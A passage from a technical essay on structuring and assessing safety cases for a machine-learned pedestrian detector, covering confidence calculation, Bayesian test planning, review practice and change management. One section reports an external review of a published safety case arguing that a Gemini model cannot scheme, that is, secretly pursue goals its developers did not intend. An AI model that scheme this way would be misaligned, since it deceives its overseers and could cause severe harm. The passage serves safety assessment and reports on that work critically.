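The link is a side claim on whichever step of the performance argument would fail without the supporting claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, attach one to the step that brings a test report into an argument. (John Rushby works at SRI, a Californian research institute, and Assurance 2.0 is the stricter form of safety case that he and Bloomfield developed.) This side claim has to establish that the testers tested the real item, that they followed a sound procedure correctly, and that whatever measured and judged the results was trustworthy. For the shuttle, the bottom of the performance argument becomes:

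- Claim 3: the detector missed nobody in 2,995 encounters.
  - Evidence: the final test report.
  - Side claim: the report is trustworthy.
    - Data subcase, claim 7: the labels omit very few encounters and give the right distances.
    - Competence and process subcase, claim 2: the team carried out the final test as planned, without influence from the developers.
    - Tools subcase, claim 2: the tools behind the test result recorded it correctly.

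Each line cites one claim within a subcase rather than the top claim, so that a gap in the training footage does not cast doubt on the test labels.

The citation also has to state where the cited claim applies and what would end its validity. The entries in this table are illustrative.

| Claim cited | Scope | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Data, claim 6: the encounters are representative and independent | The campus route, during hours of service, over one year | Excludes snow; counts each group as one encounter |
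| Data, claim 7: the labels are accurate | The final test footage, with version 3 of the labels | Omitting 1 encounter in 600 is acceptable only if the detector misses at most 30% of the people without labels |
| Competence and process, claim 2: the test followed the plan | The test of 20 May, on one file of weights | Lapses when the team retrains the detector |
| Tools, claim 2: the tools recorded the result correctly | Version 2.1 of the harness, with distances from the front bumper | Lapses if the definition of a miss or the position of the camera changes |

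The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that authors easily overlook simple mismatches in units or reference points between two parts. In the goal structuring notation, an author can cite a claim from another part by drawing an "away goal", a box that shows the claim and names the module that supports it.

Doubt about a side claim can be passed to the parent claim by a rule that uses no numbers. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, mark every claim as true, false or uncertain, and allow "true" and "false" only where the knowledge behind them is strong or the team can control an assumption. The parent claim takes the value of its subclaim if the side claim is true, and becomes uncertain if the side claim is false or uncertain. For example, if a harness counts late reports as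 successes, the detector's miss rate is unknown but not necessarily bad, so "uncertain" is the right value.

Hafver and colleagues give the example of a learned tool that looks for cracks in photographs. On test images, it found cracks about as often as human experts did. They want to claim that the tool matches an expert who inspects the structure in person. This requires a side claim that experts do as well with photographs as on site. Nobody had settled whether experts find more cracks on site, so the main claim stays uncertain however good the test result is. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real cases.

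Under this rule, the claim about the shuttle's miss rate would become uncertain as soon as the reviewer reported the dusk footage. The rule is less helpful when the team believes all the cited claims, but some more firmly than others, and wants to know which to strengthen.

### Formulas for combining confidence

The 2021 template by Bloomfield and colleagues has a place for a "calculus of confidence" but leaves its content to future research. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes one. Confidence is an assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Assessors assign confidence only after they have checked that the argument is logically sound and resolved every serious defeater. They start with the evidence and work upwards. At each step they combine the confidence in the subclaims, then multiply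 the result by the confidence in the side claim. They can assess a separate subcase once and use the result wherever the case cites it, "like a subroutine".

How the subclaims combine depends on why there are several of them. Diverse subclaims each support the whole parent claim in a different way, so the parent claim remains in doubt only where all of them fail. The doubts therefore multiply:

doubt in the parent = doubt 1 × doubt 2 × …

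In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automatic code analysis gives 90%. The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which leaves 99.5% confidence. This holds only if the two methods fail independently, which needs a side claim. With 90% confidence in that side claim, the result drops to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone.

Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard. Here the confidence in the parent is a weighted average:

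confidence in the parent = weight 1 × confidence 1 + weight 2 × confidence 2 + …

The weights are shares of the total risk, so they add up to one. Suppose one hazard carries 60% of the risk, another 30%, and everything else 10%, and we are 90%, 95% and 80% confident, respectively, that the design deals with them. The weighted average is 90.5%. This describes how much of the risk the argument deals with, so an author should not quote it as the probability that all three subclaims are true, which is only about 68% if they are independent.

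Cumulative subclaims build on one another, and the parent claim needs all of them. The assessor multiplies the confidence in each by the confidence in the next, given that the earlier ones are true:

confidence in the parent = confidence in A × confidence in B given A × confidence in C given A and B

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with figures from Barrett and colleagues' *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). The claim was that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company would have to detect any new kind of cyber attack within a day, revise the safety case within five more days, and take the system offline within one day after that. The assessors' confidence in the three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. Barrett and colleagues had two formulas for combining these figures. Adding the doubts gives more than 100%, and so no confidence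 in the claim, while multiplying the confidences gives 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each figure already assumes the previous step succeeded, so 21.8% is exact for those inputs.

The shuttle's four parts also belong together this way. Suppose the assessor has 0.95 confidence in the miss rate if the test is sound, and 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 confidence in the cited claims on data, process and tools. The table shows the result of each formula.

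| Treatment of the four parts | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, with independent doubts | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 | 0.79 |
| All needed, with any dependence between the doubts | 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03) | at least 0.77 |
| Equal parts of a partition | (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.97) ÷ 4 | 0.94 |
| Diverse support | 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.03 | 0.99999 |

Only the first two treatments are right. Under the diversity formula, an assessor who was certain that the harness worked would have to be certain that the detector met its requirement, even without any test results. But a correct harness only lets people trust the test results, and is not itself evidence of a low miss rate.

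The product also shows where more work would help most. Even a perfect performance result would leave the total at 0.83, because the three supporting claims limit it. Raising the confidence in performance from 0.95 to 0.99 with a longer test brings the total to 0.82, while raising the confidence in the data from 0.90 to 0.97 brings it to 0.85. For a total of 0.95, the doubt in the four parts could add up to 5 percentage points, or 1.25 each.

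The remaining 0.21 is not the probability that the detector is bad, since a good detector can have a bad test. To turn the doubt into risk, Bloomfield and Rushby weigh the risk if the argument is right against the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the miss rate could be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The miss rate to plan for is then:

0.79 × 0.001 + 0.21 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0029

That is nearly three times the limit, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

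The team should multiply confidences only across the few claims that the performance argument cites. A case with 256 items of evidence, each with 99% confidence, would end up with less than 8% confidence if the team multiplied them all. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this shrinkage in 2022 and no longer recommend multiplying except where every part is necessary, as it is here.

### Deriving the worst-case prior

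To get the 0.95 probability for performance, the team has to combine the classical test with its prior confidence, which comes from the claims about training data, the training process and the development tools. The test's 95% confidence can't go into the product, because it isn't the probability that the performance claim is true.

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible miss rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that nobody can justify so much detail, and that with few or no failures the invented detail strongly affects the answer. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes one or two statements that the evidence justifies. Of all the prior distributions consistent with those statements, the method uses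 the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

Suppose the subcases justify a confidence of *t* that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and nothing more. The detector then gets through *n* encounters without a miss. The worst-case prior follows in three steps:

1. The share *t* belongs somewhere between 0 and 1 in 10,000. A detector with miss rate *x* gets through the test with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ, so a higher *x* makes the good result less likely and gains less support from it. The worst case puts the whole share at exactly 1 in 10,000.
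2. The share 1 − *t* belongs above 1 in 10,000. Any part of it at or below 1 in 1,000 would count in favour of the claim, so the worst case puts none there.
3. Among the miss rates above 1 in 1,000, those closest to the limit are the most likely to survive the test. The worst case puts the whole share 1 − *t* just above the limit.

Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest possible confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000:

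confidence = *t* × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (*t* × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − *t*) × 0.999ⁿ)

For this to reach 0.95, the number of encounters must satisfy:

*n* ≥ ln(19 × (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*) ÷ ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.999)

| Prior confidence *t* | Encounters needed without a miss | Days of filming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 830 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2,329 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 5,710 | 29 |

When *t* is below about 0.56, the prior does not reduce the classical requirement of 2,995 encounters. An assessor with *t* = 0.5 who sees that many without a miss can claim only 93.7% confidence. At *t* = 0.95 the formula requires no test, because the team already believes the claim as strongly as it needs to. An assessor should therefore examine a high *t* at least as closely as the test report.

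### What the method gives for autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues compare their results with a study by the American research organisation RAND, which calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the classical method, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to support that rate with 95% confidence. If the developers are already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million. For vehicles on restricted sites, with the same two rates as in the shuttle example, Zhao and colleagues find that a strong prior reduces the requirement to fewer than 1,000 miles.

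After a single failure, prior confidence can increase the testing required instead of reducing it. For a stricter limit of about 4 fatalities per billion miles, one fatality raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion for a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. This happens because the worst-case prior then moves the share *t* to the lowest rate it allows, where the observed fatality was least likely. The assessor must therefore also justify a lowest possible rate, or the worst-case confidence falls to zero. If the shuttle team could argue that no such detector does better than 1 miss in 100,000, then with *t* = 0.9 and one miss it would need about 5,400 encounters, compared with about 4,740 under the classical plan with one miss.

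The method also can't support a claim stronger than the prior. If the prior concerns a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, no number of successful encounters will justify claiming a lower rate.

Zhao and colleagues extend the calculation to a changed vehicle. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the developers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs another 19 million miles. If they are only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start. The old version had a strong prior about its own safety, which the new one gets only indirectly.

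The worst-case prior depends on the claim being assessed, and a team that forgets this can become overconfident while trying to be cautious. Suppose *t* = 0.9 and the detector has handled 300 encounters without a miss. The prior that gives the highest average miss rate puts the bad share at a miss rate of about 1 in 280. If the team uses that prior for the claim about 1 in 1,000, it gets 96% confidence, rather than the 92% that the correct worst case gives, and may stop testing.

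Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for a different claim, that software will handle a certain number of future demands without failure. After 830 successful encounters with *t* = 0.9, their formula gives the detector at least a 97% chance of not missing any of the next day's 200 encounters. In this worst case, the bad share now has a miss rate of about 1 in 820. They also warn that such results can change significantly if trials are even slightly dependent, so the side claim about independent encounters matters as much here as in the classical calculation.

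The hardest part is justifying *t*. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, turned out to be as good as their developers had hoped. For the shuttle, those systems would be earlier detectors from the same team. But to show with 95% confidence that even one of them missed at most 1 person in 10,000, someone would have had to observe it in almost 30,000 encounters without a miss.

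The vehicle example avoids part of this difficulty because its prior can rest on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify without machine learning. A detector contains no comparable subsystem, so the shuttle team should plan for at least 2,995 encounters rather than count on 830.

### Shared causes

The product formula treats doubts about the different parts as independent, but in a small company the same people may have labelled the footage, run the test and written the harness. In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby gave an example from ordinary software. One operating system kernel may both stop programs from taking each other's processor time and stop them from overwriting each other's memory, although the two claims look separate.

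When an argument needs all its claims to be true, a shared cause of failure makes the calculation little worse. Claims that tend to fail together also tend to be true together, so the probability that all four of the shuttle's claims are true could be higher than the 0.79 calculated by assuming independence. It could be as high as 0.90, the probability of the weakest claim. Subtracting the sum of the four doubts from 1 gives 0.77, which is a lower bound however the claims depend on each other.

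An argument can understate doubt when it counts two things as separate support. Suppose the assessor has 95% confidence in each of the two scoring programs, and they agree. If their errors are independent, the probability that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But suppose that 3 of the 5 percentage points of doubt in each come from the possibility that both programmers misread the definition of a miss in the same way. The probability that both programs are wrong is then about 3%, twelve times as high.

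An assessor can also calculate the harm from having one company label both the training and the test footage. As in the earlier example, a good detector misses 1 person in 10,000 and a bad one misses 1 in 500. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company systematically overlooks people in dark coats. If it does, the chance of a bad detector rises from 10% to 60%, and a bad detector passes the full test half the time. An assessor who treats the faults in the training and test labels as independent will calculate a 0.5% probability that a detector is bad despite passing. Including the shared cause raises that probability to 2.3%.

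For dependencies like this, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain factor and arrows showing which factors affect others. In their example, a faulty specification affects both a program and how its test results are judged, so a wrong program may pass. They admit they invented the probabilities, and they value the exercise mainly because it forces people to think about the dependencies. A tool can't generate a useful network from the safety case alone, because the argument doesn't record these dependencies.

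The shuttle team can start by listing each cited claim with who produced the evidence, from which footage and with which tools. A name that appears twice may be a shared cause. The labelling company would appear under the training data, the test data and the competence records, so the team could have someone else label the test footage.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting can inflate the prior. Suppose the development records justify *t* = 0.7, and the detector then gets through 830 encounters without a miss. Those figures give 83% confidence. The team takes the good result as a sign that its process was excellent, raises *t* to 0.9 and reruns the formula with the same 830 encounters. Confidence rises to 95%, but the extra 12 points come from using the test twice. The team can prevent this by writing down *t* and the reasons for it before the test, in the same dated document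 as the test plan.

Development tests may contribute to *t*, as long as their encounters don't also appear in the final count. The team should check whether separate records describe the same event. For example, a review of the data split might appear in both the data subcase and the process subcase, and an assessor could mistake it for two reviews.

The same doubt can also appear twice and make the result too pessimistic. Suppose the 0.10 doubt about the data already includes the possibility that the labellers were careless, and the 0.05 doubt about the process consists entirely of that possibility. Counting it once gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.83. Recording each doubt in only one subcase, and referring to it from the other, avoids the repetition.

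### Putting label errors and scope inside the calculation

Kläs and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer institute for software engineering in Germany, would move some of these doubts out of the supporting subcases. They observe that most safety cases for learned components give a number for the failure rate but discuss test data quality only in words. The developers typically argue that they reduced data errors as far as was reasonably practicable. That argument is enough only if the remaining errors are too few to matter, and in the experience of Kläs and colleagues, data that good would usually cost far more than is reasonable. They therefore include the remaining errors in the failure rate, as they do with inputs from outside the operating domain.

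For labels, they assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a failure:

true failure rate ≤ failure rate in the test + share of wrong labels

In the stop-sign test, if every label was correct, a detector could pass by missing fewer than 149 of 100,000 signs. If 1 label in 1,000 was wrong, it had to miss fewer than 64 to pass.

Checks that run while the vehicle drives can recover some of this loss. Suppose 0.05% of inputs come from outside the domain, which lowers the permitted failure rate in the test from 0.2% to about 0.15%, before any deduction for labels. If a monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures in a trial, the team can claim with high confidence that it catches at least 30%, and the permitted rate rises to 0.21%. A position check that detects when the car has left the country raises it to 0.25%. Kläs and colleagues do not raise the rate for more advanced detectors of unfamiliar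 input, because nobody can collect a representative sample of such input to test them on.

The shuttle team could divide up its permitted 1 miss in 1,000 the same way. If it allows 0.2 per 1,000 for encounters outside the operating domain and 0.3 for people without labels, 0.5 is left for the test, so the team needs twice as many encounters.

Any doubt that can be quantified is better treated as an allowance in the calculation. The claim "the labels omit few enough people to stay within the allowance" is either true or false, and the volunteer clips can support it. "The labels are accurate" is always slightly false, because labels are never perfect, so a confidence of 0.90 in it is hard to interpret. Once the calculation includes the allowance, the doubt about the data should cover only the possibility that the allowance is too small. Otherwise the same omissions are counted twice.

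Other doubts can't be quantified and should stay in the side claims. For example, either someone trained the detector on the test footage or nobody did, and no sensible adjustment to the miss rate covers both possibilities. Kläs and colleagues work out the formula only for wrong labels and leave biased collection and correlated data for later. Expert judgement is also still needed, because no test can fully establish how often the shuttle will meet conditions outside its operating domain.

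### Whether the numbers deserve trust

The strongest criticism of quantified confidence comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they examined twelve methods, of which five used Bayesian belief networks, six used other theories of evidence, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they looked for evidence that it worked, tried to reproduce the published example, and then varied the example to see whether the answer became implausible. Most proposals had no experimental or historical support, only an illustration in which the answer looked reasonable. For nine of the twelve, varying the example produced implausible answers. The researchers worry that the appearance of rigour will lead people to trust bad numbers, and they want the methods validated further before anyone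 relies on them to decide whether to release a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby retell several of the counterexamples. In one, almost nobody believes one of twenty subclaims, but the average confidence stays high because the other nineteen are strong. In another, two subclaims have confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten parts with 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%, though nobody has learned anything new. In a third, a safety claim depends on a complete list of hazards. When confidence in the list falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, one published method lowers the confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%.

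They reply that their own method passes these tests. It multiplies by the confidence in the side claim, so the doubtful hazard list reduces the result to almost zero. They say assessors would reject the argument with the unbelievable twentieth subclaim as unsound before calculating anything. They call the split-subclaim example contrived, because each of ten smaller test campaigns would deserve less confidence than the whole.

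The reply is convincing for the hazard list but weaker for the other two. It relies on assessors to discard weak claims first, but in the example from Barrett and colleagues, confidence in detection was 48%. Nobody should have judged that claim true, so Bloomfield and Rushby should, by their own rules, have stopped before reaching 21.8%. Their answer on the split subclaim relies on people lowering their confidence by the right amount when a claim gets smaller, but they offer no experiment to show this. Graydon and Holloway's main objection still stands, because Bloomfield and Rushby support the new method with derivations and examples but give no record of how often claims at a given confidence turned out to be true.

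The result also depends on the convention chosen. Hafver and colleagues mention a numerical version of their rule in which a failed side claim leaves a 50% chance that the parent claim is true. For the shuttle, this version would give 0.87 instead of 0.79 from the same inputs. They advise against it because the number would look more precise than the knowledge behind it justifies.

Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of both words and numbers misleading people. Officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. In the case of the Challenger space shuttle, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby want numbers only to supplement logical review and the search for defeaters, mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where to focus effort.

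The criticism applies differently to conservative Bayesian inference, which was not among the twelve methods. Its worst-case result is mathematically proven, so anyone who accepts *t* and the independence of the encounters has to accept it. But *t* is still a human judgement, and the result will be wrong if that judgement is.

For the shuttle, the assessor could refuse approval while any cited claim is uncertain, however high the product is. The team could still use the 0.79 to see that it should improve the data subcase before filming more encounters.

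## Reviewing the case and keeping it current

An assessor who refuses approval while any cited claim is uncertain must first find the uncertain claims, which is slow. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people reviewed a published safety case. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four months of one person's work in total, while the shuttle's assessor may have only two weeks.

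### Writing for the assessor

The six reviewers had to guess at information that belongs on a case's first page. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment. The case did not define "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as at least $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The difference matters because evidence that is strong enough for a research team could be far too weak for the people who run Search and Android.

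A cover page would spare the shuttle's assessor this guesswork. It should give:

- the decision that the case supports, such as permission to carry passengers for one year
- the version of the detector, and the route, hours and weather in which it may run
- the definition of a miss
- every claim that the performance argument takes from a subcase, with the name of the person who answers for it
- the events that end the case's validity, such as retraining

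Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists six principles from the 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. A safety case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Four documents full of cross-references are not document-lite, even if the performance argument is a succinct single page. The team should therefore delete anything in a subcase that no link points to.

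### An order of review

The assessor can go through the case in four passes:

1. Read the performance argument alone, and write down what it concludes and what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold.
2. Follow each link to its subcase, and check that the cited claim exists and has evidence under it.
3. Compare the claim that the performance argument relies on with the claim that the subcase proves.
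4. Attack each part with defeaters.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses criteria from Tim Kelly's work on reviewing arguments, which also require a reviewer to understand the case before criticising it. The reviewer identifies the claims and how they connect, checks that the case expresses them completely and unambiguously, and only then looks for defeaters. Several assessors should each do the first pass separately, as the six reviewers did, so that one person's early opinion does not influence the others.

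*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) provides a simple test for the second pass. Every branch of a finished argument must end in evidence, an assumption, an accepted residual risk or a reference to a completed subcase.

The third pass is tedious because the claim an argument needs and the claim the evidence supports usually look alike. Google DeepMind's case relies on the claim that a model needs at least basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. The reviewers found that the cited papers support only a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. In the shuttle's case, the performance argument might need labels that omit at most 1 encounter in 600, while the data subcase shows only that a second search of the training images found 1% more people. Both claims are about missing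 labels, but the evidence for the second does not support the first.

For the fourth pass, two of the reviewers each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The team also looked for counterexamples outside the safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm. The reviewers pointed to two incidents in which nobody had hidden anything: a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012. The shuttle's assessor could likewise look for counterexamples in accident reports from other shuttles.

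In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, and some complained that the search for defeaters has no stopping rule. The assessor could stop when a complete pass finds no new doubt that would change the decision. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale, assumptions and severity of each defeater, especially when someone dismisses it. If the assessor dismisses a doubt about umbrellas and records that it rarely rains on the campus, a later reviewer can reopen it when the shuttle moves to a wetter town.

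### Looking for defeaters before the assessor arrives

*Assurance 2.0 (2020)* calls competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. But these reviewers usually arrive near the end, when changes are expensive, so the people writing the case need to look for defeaters themselves.

Bloomfield and colleagues used their two workshops in this way while drafting their templates, then revised the templates using the results. The first workshop dealt with requirements for autonomous systems, and the second with the sensor and the monitors that guard against its failures. For similar sessions, they suggest some general sources of doubt, such as missing hazards, personal bias and thin test coverage, and recommend writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false.

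The shuttle team could hold a similar workshop for each subcase and invite the people who wrote the other subcases, along with a few people who have no stake in the result. One practitioner whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had written safety cases for several releases of a product before trying a method based on doubts. The method revealed about 25 new problems, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that ordinary review had missed a lot.

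Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, wants authors to challenge their argument each time they add a level to it. He is responding to criticisms that current practice suffers from confirmation bias and that safety cases are written after the design is finished or exist only as paperwork. Authors have five possible responses to each serious challenge: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an argument about operation, or plan to monitor for it. In his example of an insulin pump, the challenge is that the list of hazards may be incomplete, since it omits allergic reactions that earlier pumps had caused. The authors add the hazard, explain how they compiled the list, and set up a way for users to report new hazards.

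Independent reviewers then examine the case at project milestones, not just at the end. Hawkins advises authors to concentrate on challenges that could overturn the case, and to keep answered challenges in a separate view so they don't clutter the main argument. He has not yet tested the method on a large system. Self-review is also limited because people who share a wrong assumption will not challenge it.

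### Four failures and their signs

A split case can fail at the links between its documents even if each document is good. In the simplest failure, a link points to support that isn't there. The usual sign is a citation that names a document or a topic instead of a claim, such as "see data subcase". The six reviewers found a clear example in Google DeepMind's case. The evidence for its claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm was given as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an analogy to human employees.

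A team may also reuse a subcase outside its scope. Suppose the shuttle's makers already have a tools subcase for a delivery robot that uses the same test harness. The robot's version of the harness measures distance from the camera, but the shuttle's test needs distance from the front bumper. Every statement in the old subcase is true, but it doesn't support the shuttle's miss rate. The signs of this mistake are a version number, place or date that differs between the two ends of a link, or a subcase older than the component it supports.

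The third failure is a subcase full of compliance paperwork. An assessor can check for this by imagining that the document described a different detector. If every certificate and plan would still be true, the subcase contains no evidence about this detector. The temptation to write such a subcase is common, since 12 of the 19 practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that they prepared cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract. Only six had used their assessment of confidence to support a decision to deploy.

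The hardest failure to find is a doubt that every author assumes another has handled. Suppose the shuttle's video recorder drops frames when it overheats. The author of the data subcase considers this a tool fault. The author of the tools subcase considers recording part of data collection, so that subcase starts with the annotation software. The testers assume their footage is complete. As a result, the final test contains few encounters from hot afternoons, and no document mentions the problem. Signs of this failure include two subcases that refer to each other for the same point and a defeater without a named owner. The team can keep one list of defeaters for the whole case and ask each author to say aloud which doubts they have left to someone else.

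### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, said in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

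Haddon-Cave's 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. According to the report's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipes. At the handover, the company still gave the impression that it had completed the work. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* adds that the officer who signed off the case had "failed to check carefully".

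The summary blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In the terms used for the shuttle, the people involved had such high prior confidence that they saw no need for evidence, and they then treated the safety case as a form to complete. An open hazard is also a link with nothing to support it, and with three organisations involved, each could assume another had investigated it.

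A split would not have changed that attitude, since BAE Systems could have left the same hazards open in a better-organized document. Listing every open claim on the page that the officer signed might have helped, because an unassessed fire hazard is harder to overlook on a single page than in a large file.

### Whether separation helps reviewers

Hawkins and colleagues expected that separating the arguments would direct reviewers to weakly supported parts, but the only evidence in their 2011 paper is preliminary experience.

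Later research has mostly asked people for their opinions. Diemert and colleagues list five earlier empirical studies of assurance cases, all of which used interviews or questionnaires, with between 9 and 52 participants. They explain that real cases are difficult to study because companies keep them confidential. In their own interviews, all 19 participants relied on some form of review, but only five described checking each step of the argument systematically. One participant reported being uncomfortable with how much people trust peer review.

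A few experiments come closer. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether notation affects the structure of an author's argument, which concerns writing more than review. In security, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi compared how well 61 professionals understood risk assessments in tables and in diagrams. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, gave one group diagrams with graphical notes about risk and another the same diagrams with written notes. Both groups understood them equally well, but the one with graphical notes spent 23% less time on each task. Layout can affect how fast people read, but none of these experiments compares a split safety case with a single one.

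Such an experiment would be simple to design, but recruiting enough assessors would be difficult. Researchers could plant the same faults in a single case and a split version of it, give each version to a different group of assessors, and count the faults each group finds. They should count faults in the performance argument separately from faults in the subcases, because splitting the case might make the former easier to find and the latter harder. If half the assessors would find a particular fault in the single case and 70% would find it in the split one, the study would need about 93 assessors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Planting ten faults in each case would reduce that number, but by less than a factor of ten, because a careful assessor tends to find several.

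Until someone tests it, the argument for splitting the shuttle's safety case rests on reasoning and professional experience. That is enough to justify changing the layout, but not shortening the review.

### What a change reopens

Approval applies to one detector, on one route, with the tools and people that the case describes. The table shows which parts the team has to reopen after four common changes.

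| Change | Performance argument | Data | Competence and process | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | New final test | Training data; new test footage, with no filming day shared with the training set | Records of the new training runs and test | Output comparison and fingerprint of the new file; the harness validation stands |
| New compiler version | Repeat of the final test on the shuttle's computer | Nothing, since the old footage will do | Log of the repeat | Known bugs, output comparison and fingerprint |
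| Change of team | Nothing for the detector already tested | Any labels that new labellers produce | Competence of the newcomers, and their access to test footage | Any tool that changes hands |
| New operating area | The limit, the definition of a miss and a new final test | List of conditions, training footage and test footage | New test plan and log | The harness, if the definition of a miss changes |

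The old footage is still suitable for testing after a compiler change because the network is the same and nobody has used the footage to tune the network. A change of team does not invalidate the old test result, but it can remove unwritten knowledge, such as which point on the vehicle the 7 metres are measured from.

A new area can affect more than the data. Suppose the new route allows 20 km/h instead of 15. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it would increase from 4 metres to about 7.1. The shuttle would also travel 2.8 metres before it starts to slow. With a one-metre margin, the detector would have to report a person who is still 10.9 metres away. But the test plan starts each encounter at 10 metres, which would be too late. The team would have to rewrite the definition of a miss, then revalidate the harness and film again. If the new route is also busier, the vehicle's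 own safety case may require a lower miss rate.

Bloomfield and colleagues expect a team to assess the impact of each change before making it, and to weigh the risk of updating against the risk of leaving a known flaw in place. Because the effect of a change is hard to trace through a learned component, they recommend more tests and a staged release. The shuttle team could first run the new detector alongside the old one without letting it control the brakes, and then run it with an attendant on board.

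### Why old test results may not carry over

In ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to the display leaves the braking code untouched, so the old braking tests still count. Retraining can change every weight in a network, leaving no untouched part for which the old tests still count. Suppose a detector has trouble with people in dark coats, and the team retrains it on more footage from dusk. The new version may find those people but start to miss people under umbrellas. Its average miss rate could be the same as before even though different people are at risk.

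Bloomfield and colleagues would expect regression tests, which check that a new version performs at least as well as the old one. A short test gives little evidence here. If retraining raised the miss rate to 3 in 1,000, three times the limit, the detector would still have a 41% chance of completing 300 encounters without a miss, but almost no chance of completing 2,995.

Testing a retrained detector on the old footage avoids filming again, but it breaks the rule of using the final test only once. A team that retrained every three months and filmed new footage each time would spend at least 60 days a year filming. It may be better to collect improvements and retrain once a year, unless the detector has a fault that needs fixing sooner. The old test result can still add to prior confidence if the team has good reason to believe the new version is no worse.

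### Linking the case to data from use

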